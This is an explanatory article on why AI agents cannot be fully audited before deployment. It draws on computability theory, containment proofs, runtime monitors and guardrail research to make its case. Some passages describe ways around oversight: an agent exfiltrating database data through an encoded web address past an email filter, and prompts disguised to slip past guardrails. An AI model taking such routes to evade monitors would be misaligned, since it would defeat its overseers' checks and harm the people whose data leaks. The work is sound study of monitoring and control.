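# Limits of auditing AI systems whose behaviour is generated only at execution time

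## What does it mean for behaviour to be generated at execution time?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model's output determines actions as well as words. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of text. It produces only text, and ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, turns some of that text into actions. The harness looks up a record, runs a command or sends a message, then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next piece of text. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and deal with customers.

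A security team, an outside auditor or perhaps a regulator usually has to approve such a system before it goes into service. With other software, they can examine the product and draw some conclusions about what it will do. *Static inspection* means examining a system's code, weights, prompts, tools and permissions without running it. (The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's output.) With an agent, much of what an inspector would want to examine does not exist yet. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes the agent's "program" as spread over prompts, tools, memories, workflows and execution records, and notes that an agent may revise its memory, plans, instructions or code while it runs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says that before deployment one can inspect code and configuration "but not realized behavior". How serious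 this limit is depends on which parts are missing and why.

### One request, step by step

A shop might use a customer-service agent that can read orders, send email and issue refunds. This is an ordinary use of an agent. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, and its sample code includes an order-management agent with one tool for tracking orders and another for starting refunds.

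A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. The harness first assembles the *context*, all the text the model will receive. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this stage for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the shop's agent would work in much the same way. The context contains standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools with the arguments each accepts, a description of what the agent may do, and finally the customer's message.

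The harness sends this to the model as a sequence of tokens, integers that stand for words or parts of words, and the model returns new tokens one at a time. Each new token is normally a random draw from a probability distribution determined by the weights and the text so far, so the same context can produce different outputs. The output is either a message to the customer or a *tool call*, a short structured text containing a tool's name and arguments. Here it is a call to the order-reading tool with the number 7130.

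Nothing happens in the shop's systems until the harness checks the call against the agent's permissions and executes it. The harness adds the result (a kettle, 180 euros, delivered on Monday, with a free-text note from the courier) to the end of the context and queries the model again. The model now outputs a call to refund 180 euros. The harness issues the refund, adds the confirmation to the context, and queries again. The model then outputs a call to send an email, and after that a message with no tool call, which ends the loop. This case took three tool calls, but Bolin mentions that a single turn of a conversation can hold hundreds.

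Nobody wrote that order of actions down beforehand. With a different note from the courier, the second call might have been a different one.

A model can also write a whole program instead of making a single call. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how its Claude models write Python code that uses the tools as functions, inside loops and conditions, and how an isolated container runs it. In one example, a single script checks the spending of 20 employees against their budgets, which would otherwise take 20 round trips through the model, and only the names of those who overspent are returned to the context. The shop's agent might write a similar script after a storm to go through every late order and refund the postage. That script is new software, written shortly before it runs, and it may have bugs. In Anthropic's design, though, the script pauses at each call to one of the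 developer's tools until the developer's side supplies the result, so ordinary code can still check every refund.

| Part of the agent | Exists before deployment? | What can change during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Nothing, unless the operator switches models |
| System prompt and harness code | Yes | Nothing, unless the operator updates them |
| Tool list | Mostly | Outside tool servers can alter what they offer |
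| Permissions | Mostly | The operator can change the approval settings mid-conversation |
| Memory | Empty or partly filled | It grows and gets revised |
| Customers' messages, retrieved pages, order notes | No | All of it arrives during the run |
| Generated code, order of actions | No | All of it arises during the run |

The "mostly" entries matter to an inspector. Many agents get some of their tools from outside servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and Bolin notes that these servers can change their list of tools while the agent is running. He adds that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

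Even text that the inspector has read may later drop out of the context. When the context nears its maximum length, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns in its documentation of the agent loop that the summary may not preserve specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts again with every request. An inspector who finds a rule in an opening message therefore cannot conclude that it will still be in the context at the two-hundredth call.

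### Three rules, and what would count as breaking them

Suppose the shop sets its agent three rules:

- R1: never refund one customer more than 500 euros in a day.
- R2: never email personal data to an unapproved address.
- R3: eventually answer every request.

Whether the agent keeps them depends on its *trace*, the ordered record of the actions taken in one run. A run has to cover the whole period in which the service is up, with many customers' requests mixed together, because two 300-euro refunds in separate conversations together break R1. A record that restarted with each conversation would not show the violation.

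R1 and R3 differ in a way that computer scientists have made exact. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, in which a program that stops simply repeats its last state for ever. A property P is a set of such sequences. Write σ[i] for the first i states of σ. Then P is a *safety property* if

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ[i]β ∉ P.

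A safety property is a rule that some event never happens. If an execution breaks the rule, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair it. R1 is a safety property. If the customer with the kettle had already received 350 euros that morning, the refund of 180 took her to 530, and the trace up to that payment proves the violation. The call itself looked normal, with the right order and the right amount. Barke and Murali make the same observation about a shopping agent whose purchases are each acceptable but together exceed the budget.

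A *liveness property* is a rule that some event eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β such that αβ ∈ P. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples, guaranteed service, matches R3 almost word for word. However long a customer has waited, the answer may still come, so no finite trace can prove a violation. A year of logs can therefore show that the agent violated R1, but never that it violated R3.

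A limit on the number of steps is not enough to satisfy R3. Anthropic's documentation describes such a limit, and a run that reaches it ends with an error and no final response, so the customer still has no answer. A deadline works better. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, observes that a guarantee of access to some resource becomes a safety property once it includes a maximum waiting time. Similarly, a log can show that the rule "Answer every request within 48 hours" has been broken, and most shops would probably prefer this rule to R3 as it stands.

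R2 is a safety property if it means that no email containing certain listed items goes to an address off the approved list, which is the reading used here. It is not one under a broader reading, in which an outsider must not be able to *infer* personal data from the emails. Suppose the agent ends its messages to a supplier with one stock phrase when a customer is in debt and with another when she is not. No single trace reveals the leak, because finding it requires comparing the trace with what the agent would have written had the facts been different. Schneider uses information flow cases like this one to show that some security policies are not properties of individual executions.

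A trace is also limited to what the harness records. If the log has the recipient of each email but not the body, nobody can check R2 from it. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that a rule cannot be checked if a required field is missing from every relevant record, however many events the log contains.

### Approving a system, and watching it

An inspector, whether a person or a program, can wrongly approve a system that breaks the rule or wrongly refuse one that complies. A *sound* inspector never approves a system that breaks the rule, though it may refuse some that comply. A *complete* inspector approves every system that complies. Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* gives the example of a bank that screens card payments. A bank that rejects every payment is sound because it lets no fraud through, but it is not complete because it also rejects legitimate payments.

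For R1, an inspector could approve an agent only if the harness code adds up each customer's refunds and refuses any payment that would take the day's total past 500 euros. This inspector is sound if it reads the code correctly and no refund can bypass that code. It is not complete, because it rejects an agent that lacks the check but whose model would never overpay. Meyer thinks soundness should normally come first, but he also warns from experience that "false alarms kill an analyzer" because people stop reading its reports.

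All the alternatives to static inspection require running the agent. *Emulation* means running it in an artificial environment before release, with invented customers and a mail server that delivers no mail, and recording what it does. A *behavioural signature* is a pattern of actions, rather than code, that identifies a known kind of harmful conduct. One example is reading many customers' records in quick succession and then writing to an address the shop has never used. A *runtime monitor* observes the agent in real use and may raise an alert or intervene. A *gate* is a monitor that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. It can fail by allowing a violating action, which is a *miss*, or by stopping a compliant one, which is a *false block*.

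Barke and Murali use a refund to illustrate a gate. The agent proposes to pay, but the monitor finds that the customer has not yet shipped the returned item and blocks the call. The agent then asks for confirmation of the return. The gate can do this because it has access to the real order, which no one had before deployment. Schneider defines monitors of this type as observing only the steps of the current execution, without information about its future or about other possible executions. Compilers and theorem provers, by contrast, work from a static representation of a program and can draw conclusions about all of its executions.

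### Three obstacles to inspection in advance

Three separate reasons prevent an inspector from drawing such conclusions about the refund agent, though discussions of unpredictable AI often treat them as one.

One obstacle to auditing an agent in advance is that its inputs do not exist yet. At a shop whose agent handles refunds, nobody has read tomorrow's messages or courier notes. This alone is a fairly mild obstacle, since it applies to every program that takes input. A conventional refund routine might contain a line that stops a payment if the day's total exceeds 500, and an inspector can see that it works for all customers without knowing who they will be. The difficulty is greater with an agent because its inputs determine part of what code would determine in a conventional program. A sentence in a courier's note can change which tool the agent calls next, and the agent's memory can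 carry the effect into later requests.

Another obstacle is that nobody can read the weights as rules. If the shop handed over every number in the model, the inspector would find no line that corresponds to the 500-euro limit. This obstacle would remain even if the inspector knew all the inputs. With a closed list of a thousand possible messages, the inspector could emulate the model by running it on each one and recording the output, but still could not read the weights as rules.

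The last arises even without AI or missing information. Consider a short program that tries whole numbers in turn as solutions to a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, and issues a refund if it finds one. Every line is easy to understand, and the program takes no input. Yet mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether a whole-number solution exists, so no algorithm can determine, for every such program, whether it will issue the refund. A yes-or-no question about programs is *undecidable* when no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program. Undecidability rules out less than people often assume. Meyer points out that it excludes a general analyser that is always right about every program, but leaves room for analysers that give correct answers about very large classes of programs.

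Conventional software already has the first and last of these obstacles, and some of its code exists only at run time. JavaScript, the main language of web pages, has a function called eval that executes a piece of text as code. In *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues report that almost all JavaScript programs above a certain size use it. A practical analysis tool may treat eval as doing nothing unless it can work out the text in advance. Every realistic tool they knew of for analysing whole programs deliberately made unsound choices of this sort.

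Randomness is not new either. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) surveyed 262 papers in *Beyond Component Testing* and list randomness among the ways agents depart from the assumptions of classical testing, since one starting state can lead to different sequences of actions. But they concede that these are the assumptions of simplified, component-focused testing. Barke and Murali compare token sampling to a thread scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which task runs next. Programmers have long built predictable software by constraining what the scheduler may do.

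In these respects, an agent differs from other software only in degree, but the difference is large. An analyser that ignores eval on a shop's website may still cover most of what the website does. An analyser that ignored the text an agent generates would miss almost all of the agent's behaviour, because every action it takes starts as newly generated text.

The unreadable weights come closer to a difference in kind. Machine code without its source is also hard to read, but its instructions have defined meanings, and a patient analyst can usually find the comparison with 500 if there is one. An analyst can trace a model's arithmetic just as exactly and still not find anything that looks like a rule about refunds. The shop can avoid this problem for R1 by putting the sum and the comparison into the harness, where an inspector can read them. R2 is harder to move there because something has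 to judge whether a sentence contains personal data. If a fixed list of fields isn't enough, another model has to make that judgement, and it can also be wrong.

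## Can any procedure tell in advance whether a program will misbehave?

No procedure can tell in advance, for every program, whether it will misbehave. The proof starts from the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that this problem is undecidable.

Suppose somebody had written a program D that takes the code of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether p stops on x. A programmer could then use D to build another program, G. Given the code of a program p, G runs D to find out whether p stops when its input is its own code. G then loops forever if D reports that p stops, and stops if D reports that p never stops. When G is run on its own code, it does the opposite of what D reports about it. D's report is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that D is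 always correct, so D cannot exist.

An inspector can run the program p instead of analysing it, but this gives an answer only if p stops. After a year of waiting, the inspector still does not know whether p will stop a second later.

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to almost everything else about what a program computes. Let φₚ be the function that a program p computes: it gives p's output for each input and is undefined wherever p never stops. Let C be any collection of such functions, for example those that return 0 on every input. *Rice's theorem* is that no algorithm can determine, for every program p in a universal language, whether φₚ belongs to C, unless C contains the functions of all programs or of none. (A universal language is one in which a programmer can express any computation.)

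The proof shows that an algorithm for deciding whether a program's function is in C would also solve the halting problem. Suppose the function of a program that never stops on any input is outside C. (If it is inside, the same argument works for the functions outside C.) Some other program q has its function in C. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, we can write a program r that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then behaves like q. If M stops on w, r computes the same function as q, so its function is in C. If M never stops on w, r never produces anything, so its function is outside C. Deciding whether r's function is in C would therefore determine whether M stops on w.

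The theorem concerns what programs compute, so it doesn't apply to questions about their text, such as whether a program contains the word "refund", which an algorithm can easily check. The theorem also doesn't apply to languages too weak to express every computation, such as one without loops or recursion, in which every program stops. A refund is an action, which strictly speaking is not part of a program's output, so a theorem of this kind covers the shop's rules only if actions count as part of what the program produces.

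### The virus that contains its own detector

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, used Turing's trick on a practical security question. A computer virus is a program that infects other programs by inserting copies of itself, possibly altered ones. Cohen supposed that a procedure D could tell from any program's code whether it was a virus, and wrote a program that uses D on itself. Stripped down, it is:

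```
if D(this program) = "virus":  do nothing
otherwise:                     infect other programs
```

The program infects nothing if D returns "virus" and spreads if D returns anything else, so D is wrong either way. Cohen used the same argument to show that no procedure can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, even when both are evolved forms of one virus.

He also considered detecting viruses by their behaviour and found it no easier. A compiler, which translates source code into a program that a machine can run, counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. A virus also makes the same kinds of requests to the operating system as legitimate programs do.

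Cohen did allow that each virus can be detected by some scheme specific to it, and he concluded that every infection is detectable. For example, if every infected file starts with the line 1234567, a modified run command can refuse to run files that start that way. This works only until the attacker changes the line to 123456.

Cohen had shown that every detector gets some virus wrong, though not necessarily the same one. Sixteen years later, two researchers at IBM, Chess and White (2000), described a single virus that no algorithm detects without error, even when the defender has a sample and understands it completely (*An Undetectable Computer Virus*).

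Each copy of Chess and White's virus contains a subroutine, which the copy runs on its own code. If the subroutine answers "yes", the copy quits. Otherwise it spreads, replacing the subroutine in the new copy with a randomly generated program. The original copy's subroutine always answers "no", so the virus can start spreading. Because the random program could be any program, one possible descendant has the defender's own detector as its subroutine. If the detector flags that descendant, the descendant quits without spreading, so the detector has flagged a harmless program. If the detector passes it, the descendant spreads, so the detector has missed a copy of the virus. Chess and White then relaxed the standard to allow a detector to mistake one virus for another. The detector still fails, because the program it wrongly flags contains no virus of any kind.

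They thought the practical effect was small, and they were surely right. The program flagged in error contains all the code of a virus and just happens to stay idle, so no user would object. They pointed out that real scanners would also raise false alarms on an enormous number of harmless programs that have never been on anybody's computer. The two proofs do allow a buyer of antivirus software to reject, without examining it, any claim to detect all viruses, known and unknown, without error. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that defenders should redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

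### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the argument to AI. They imagine a machine far more capable than any human, running a program R on input D from the outside world, and ask for a procedure Harm(R, D) that decides whether the run will harm people. In their proof, which needs no self-reference, they take any program T and input I and build a program that runs T on I in isolation, then performs one explicitly harmful action. This program does harm exactly when T stops on I, so a correct Harm procedure would solve the halting problem.

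The same construction works for the shop, with a refund of 501 euros as the harmful action. Therefore, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will break R1, the rule against refunding one customer more than 500 euros in a day.

That result is sound, but it does not by itself establish the claim in the paper's title. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, whereas a superintelligent machine would be one particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that such a machine can simulate every other program on every input. If one fixed machine will run whatever code it receives, no algorithm can sort all its possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones. But it may still be possible to analyse a given machine on a given input, and engineers might still be able to build a machine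 whose harmful actions are easy to rule out.

They anticipate the objection that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, could settle the question. They answer that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a universal language and take the state of the world as its input. The language is a weak reason, because a programmer can also write the conventional refund routine, with its readable 500-euro limit, in a universal language.

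The result also depends heavily on how containment is defined. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and *allows it to run otherwise*. In the terms used for inspectors, the strategy has to be both sound and complete. A strategy that also stopped some harmless runs would not count, although most people worried about a dangerous machine would accept it. When the paper appeared in a journal and drew press attention, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the argument does not preclude practical work on the safety of future systems.

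### What finite evidence can confirm

So no inspector can always reach a correct verdict. An auditor might settle for an inspector that sometimes searches forever but whose approvals are always right and come with evidence that others can check. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what such an inspector can do. In his setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and the inspector has the rules and may read the code and run it for any length of time.

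A set of programs is *confirmable* if some algorithm eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run for ever on non-members. Pérez-Acle shows that a set is confirmable exactly when it has a checkable rulebook. The rulebook includes a verifier V, which takes a program p and a proposed certificate c, always finishes, and accepts or rejects. A program is in the set exactly when V accepts at least one certificate for it. Given such a verifier, an algorithm can confirm membership by trying c = 0, 1, 2 and so on until V accepts. Given an algorithm that confirms membership, the certificate can be a number of steps, and V can check whether the algorithm accepts p within that many steps.

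An inspector can confirm that a program stops by running it and waiting, but no general procedure can confirm that a program never stops. If one existed, the inspector could alternate between running the program and applying that procedure. One of the two would eventually give an answer for any program, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

An inspector can confirm every violation of a rule against some forbidden action, such as R1, by running the program until the forbidden refund occurs. The certificate is the number of steps this took. Not every case of compliance can be confirmed, however. The program built from Alfonseca and colleagues' recipe runs M on w internally and refunds 501 euros if M stops, so it complies exactly when M never stops. A rulebook that could confirm every compliant program could therefore confirm every case of never stopping, which is impossible.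 Hence, for a safety property like R1, no sound inspector that backs its approvals with checkable evidence is complete, even with unlimited time.

Safety is the easiest rule Pérez-Acle studies. Another rule, confidentiality, is the broader reading of R2. It requires that an outsider cannot infer a secret, such as whether a customer is in debt, from the messages. The outsider sees the messages and their order but has no clock, and cannot tell whether a program has finished or is still working.

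Suppose a program runs M on w and publishes the secret if M stops. It complies exactly when M never stops, so no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. Some violations can't be confirmed either. Suppose another program sends "hello" at once if the customer has no debt, but if she has debt, it first runs M on w and sends "hello" only when M stops. If M stops, an outsider receives the same message in both cases and learns nothing. If M never stops, the outsider receives a message only when she has no debt, so the program leaks whether she has debt. Confirming this leak would require confirming that M never stops. Leaks that can't be confirmed depend on a silence that might still end, but many others are easy to confirm. For example, if the program sends different phrases in the two cases, an inspector can see the difference by running both.

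R3 requires the agent to eventually answer every request. For this rule too, no procedure can confirm every case of compliance or every violation. Suppose the customers are numbered, and a program handles customer n by running M on w for n steps, replying if M has not stopped by then and otherwise looping forever. If M never stops, every customer gets a reply. If M stops at step one million, only the first 999,999 customers do. Compliance therefore again depends on M never stopping. A second program, which ignores the customer's number, runs M on w and replies only when M stops, violates R3 exactly when M never stops.

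Alpern and Schneider's definition already implied that no finite trace can prove a violation of R3. Pérez-Acle's result is stronger because his inspector has the code as well as the trace. Confidentiality and response are also strictly harder to decide than safety. An inspector with an imaginary device that correctly answered every halting question could decide the safety rule for all programs, but not the confidentiality or response rules.

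Pérez-Acle also characterises the rules about visible behaviour that evidence can confirm. A set of programs defined by such a rule is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can list finite records such that a program belongs to the set if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them. Each record covers finitely many inputs and finitely many events on each input. So further behaviour must never remove a program from the set, and some finite stretch of behaviour must be enough to put it there. "Has made a forbidden refund" meets both requirements. "Never makes a forbidden refund" fails because a program that has done nothing wrong so far may still make a forbidden refund later. "Answers every customer" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many customers.

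This leaves rule writers some options. The shop cannot expect a checkable rulebook to confirm every program that never overpays, but it could require that, on a specified test request, the agent write to the audit log before doing anything else. One run can confirm this, and nothing the agent does later changes the result. This requirement is much weaker than what the shop wanted, but extending it to every possible request would make it unconfirmable again, because no finite record covers them all.

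### A program that is safe if Goldbach was right

The programs in these proofs contain an unspecified M, which can make the difficulty look like a trick. Pérez-Acle gives an example with nothing unspecified in it. In the shop's terms it is:

```
for n = 4, 6, 8, 10, ...:
    if n is not the sum of two primes:  refund 501 euros
```

In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program complies with R1 if and only if he was right. Like the earlier program that looked for solutions to an equation, it takes no input and is easy to read. Running it will eventually prove a violation if the conjecture is false, but can never prove compliance if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample. To certify the program, an inspector would have to prove the conjecture, which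 Karazoupis (2026) still treated as unsettled on 4 December 2026 in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

A similar program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. The proof is a library of about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that work on Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, endorsed it the next day. The search program did not change that week, but an inspector who had no grounds to approve it on 19 November had them two days later, in the form of a proof vastly longer than the program.

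Undecidability means that no single algorithm can give the right answer for every program. Any one program still has a yes-or-no answer, which people may be able to find and prove by whatever method works. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settles whether each machine in an entire class ever stops. The class consists of Turing machines, the simple theoretical computers on which Turing based his proof, that have five internal states and two tape symbols and start on a blank tape. Removing redundant cases left 181,385,789 machines to settle, and a proof checker called Coq verified the result.

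No universal method exists, so the researchers used a series of partial ones, each able to determine whether the machines in a large family ever stop. Most of these methods look for a set of configurations that includes every one the machine reaches, contains no stopping configuration, and has no step leading out of it. Such a set is finite evidence that the machine never stops. These methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many for anyone to have found the loop by watching the machine run. In 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues cited about 40 unresolved five-state machines to illustrate how hard containment would be. All of them now have proofs.

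This kind of success has limits even for single programs. Blanchard and colleagues note that a machine with 25 states can encode Goldbach's conjecture. Another, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never stops, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no proof from those axioms can show that it never stops.

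### The safe program that a rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle shows that every sound rulebook has a blind spot of this kind, and that the program in it need not be much longer than the rulebook's own verifier. Suppose V is the verifier of a rulebook that approves only programs complying with R1, and its code is n bits long. Consider the program q:

```
for c = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    if V(code of q, c) = accept:  refund 501 euros
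```

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can work on its own code in this way. If V accepted a certificate for q, then q would find it and make the forbidden refund. The rulebook would then have approved a violating program, which contradicts the assumption that the rulebook is sound. Therefore V accepts no certificate for q, the search never ends, and q never refunds anything. This means q complies with R1, but the rulebook does not approve it.

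The program q consists of V plus a fixed wrapper that runs the search and refers to q's own code, so its length is n bits plus a constant that does not depend on the rulebook. When Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple verifiers, the wrapper took fewer than 950 characters.

If the rulebook is sound, someone who has followed the argument knows that q is safe and could add it to the rulebook as a special case. But the enlarged rulebook has its own verifier, and the same construction yields another program that the new rulebook omits. However often they patch the rulebook, infinitely many compliant programs remain outside it.

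The shop can accept this because it has no use for q. More generally, Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs an inspector must admit from those it may admit but doesn't have to. The inspector needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. If the shop only needs refund programs with a visible limit in the code, it can use a list of those, even though the list leaves out countless other programs that would never overpay.

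The theorems also do not give a probability of harm, as Pérez-Acle states about his own. A proof that every inspector fails on some program does not show how often such programs occur, which depends on who writes them. In his simulations, randomly generated programs rarely made the inspector fail, but a programmer who has the inspector's code can deliberately write one that does.

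## Do the impossibility proofs apply to real AI systems?

The proofs in the previous section concern programs with unlimited memory and unlimited time, and the shop's agent has neither. It runs on rented servers, its context has a maximum length, and the harness can stop it after a set number of calls. Researchers disagree about how much of the theory still applies under these limits, partly because some mean a language model and others mean an agent built on one, which is a different case.

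### A model on its own and a model in a loop

A language model that answers one message and stops performs a bounded computation, because its context holds a limited number of tokens and each new token takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a system can be evaluated exactly. Suppose the input is L bits long and a *judge function*, a program that always finishes, returns "true" or "false" for any pair of input and output. An inspector can run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge function each time. Every run ends, so the whole procedure ends with a correct answer. This also holds when the model samples randomly, because the inspector can treat the random bits as part of the input.

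The exhaustive test is intractable because 2^L is so large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. Melo and colleagues accept this and suggest a design that needs less computation, in which the system runs the judge on each output during use and sends a harmless default whenever an output fails. This gate guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, whatever the weights contain. The hard part is writing the judge, which for R1, the 500-euro limit, would also need a record of earlier refunds.

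When an agent runs the model in a loop, the guarantee can fail. Each call to the model still finishes, but the loop may not, and a judge of single outputs doesn't cover what a sequence of them does. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) also traces undecidability to this setup. Given enough storage and time, a model with an external memory or a tool for running code can carry out any computation.

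Franco and Gershenson's proof has the same form as that of Alfonseca and colleagues, but applies to an agent's loop. The agent asks the computer to run a program p on the user's input and, if p finishes, to run a dangerous program q. Predicting whether q will run therefore requires predicting whether p will finish, which no algorithm can do in every case. This policy is only a few lines long, so the difficulty does not come from unreadable weights.

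Melo and colleagues propose a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They add that this makes the agent's alignment decidable but does not ensure it. Franco and Gershenson agree that limits on context, values and running time make safety decidable, but they expect the problem to stay intractable.

### Predicting an action and checking one

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that the usual ways of governing agents fail for structural reasons. He defines a behavioural governance function as a program that takes any other program and returns "allow" exactly when that program's effects comply with the policy. Agents run code in Python and similar languages, which can express any computation, and any useful policy allows some programs and forbids others. By Rice's theorem, no such governance function can exist.

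His example is an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent queries the database, encodes the result in a web address and opens that address, which sends the data outside the company without using email. This failure is realistic, but it doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. The filter missed the leak because nobody had connected it to the browser, and the same thing could happen with an agent too simple for undecidability to arise.

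McCann also applies the theorem to runtime monitors, but its relevance depends on what the monitor has to do. No monitor can work out from an arbitrary program's code whether its next action will break a rule, but once the program has proposed a particular action, checking it may be trivial. For R1, the check takes one addition and one comparison.

McCann's remedy relies on this difference. In his design, programs can compute but cannot carry out effects themselves. They produce *directives*, structured descriptions of the requested effects, and a single boundary checks each directive before carrying it out. Because the boundary checks a piece of data, the program that produced it can be arbitrarily complex. He reports machine-checked proofs that every effect passes through the boundary. In a small timing test of 50 runs, median execution time was 0.23 milliseconds with the boundary and 0.24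 without it, so the checks added no measurable delay.

This design prevents the browser leak only if the policy covers what the browser may transmit. McCann concedes that the boundary will enforce a bad policy as strictly as a good one, and that most existing agent frameworks would need rebuilding because code in them can act directly. For R2, the rule on personal data, something must still judge the text of each email, and putting the text inside a directive doesn't make that easier.

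He is less convincing on the odds of a leak. He calculates that a monitor covering 99% of the pathways to action will miss at least one of 100 actions with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes that the agent picks its pathways independently and at random. An agent doing routine work might never use an unmonitored pathway, and an attacker who has found one will use it every time.

### Guardrails and Gödel

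Vassilev (2025) claims in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt (an input written to make a system break its policy). In June 2026 his employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presented his proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating instead of a "one and done" security model.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns a checker that accepts a statement only when it finds a valid proof, and statements of the form "every algorithm that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many possible prompts, so for any n the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. If the checker could verify the statement for at least one prompt, a program could search through all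 prompts and proofs until the checker accepted, and then output the prompt it had found. That program would need about log₂ n bits to store n, plus some fixed code, so for large n it would be shorter than n bits. But according to the verified statement, only programs longer than n bits can output that prompt. For large n, the checker can therefore never verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

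This is a real limit on proof, but the unprovable statements concern how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful or gets past a filter. The prompts in the proof even come from the set that the policy already blocks. So it does not follow that some harmful prompt evades every policy. A finite guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, though a useless one, so a valid version of the claim would at least have to require that legitimate requests get through.

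Vassilev extends the theorem to systems with a finite context, but the same gap remains. With finitely many possible prompts, a list of all the forbidden ones would be a finite guardrail, though far too long for anyone to compile.

His practical argument is better and doesn't depend on Gödel's work. People can disguise a request as a poem, a role play or a picture made of keyboard characters, and defenders can't test every disguise. Based on the paper, NIST advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. This is sensible advice for any organisation with a public chatbot, even without an impossibility proof.

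### Every real computer is finite

A computer with m bits of memory, counting its registers and its position in the program, has 2^m possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no input, each state determines the next. Within 2^m steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. An inspector who sees no forbidden refund in 2^m steps therefore knows that none will ever occur. Strictly speaking, then, the halting problem is decidable for every computer anyone has built.

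No inspector can use this method on an ordinary machine. One kilobyte of memory, enough for about half a page of text, holds 8,192 bits and so has roughly 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Melo and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that designers aim for about 2⁸⁰ steps rather than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, would take a million processors 38 years if each checked a billion states per second.

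Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that verification is impossible in principle even if systems are assumed to be finite. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. For any Turing machine, one can write a logical sentence describing a finite grid of time steps and memory cells on which the machine starts, follows its rules and eventually halts. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if the machine halts. Since no algorithm can decide whether every machine halts, no algorithm can determine, for every such sentence, whether any finite structure satisfies it. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify a safety rule across all possible finite hardware.

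He also grants that exhaustive search settles the question for any one fixed finite system, which is usually all an auditor needs. The shop wants approval for one installation with a known amount of memory, and it can ask for another inspection if it moves to a larger one.

Gumbau Mezquita answers that an advanced system may not stay fixed, because it may modify itself. Let x be the system's code and Φ(x) its code after one modification. He asks whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status, both safe or both unsafe. He shows that no algorithm can answer this for every x if Φ depends only on what a program does, Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and a technical condition holds for the program that does nothing. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, this time to the property of keeping the same safety status after modification.

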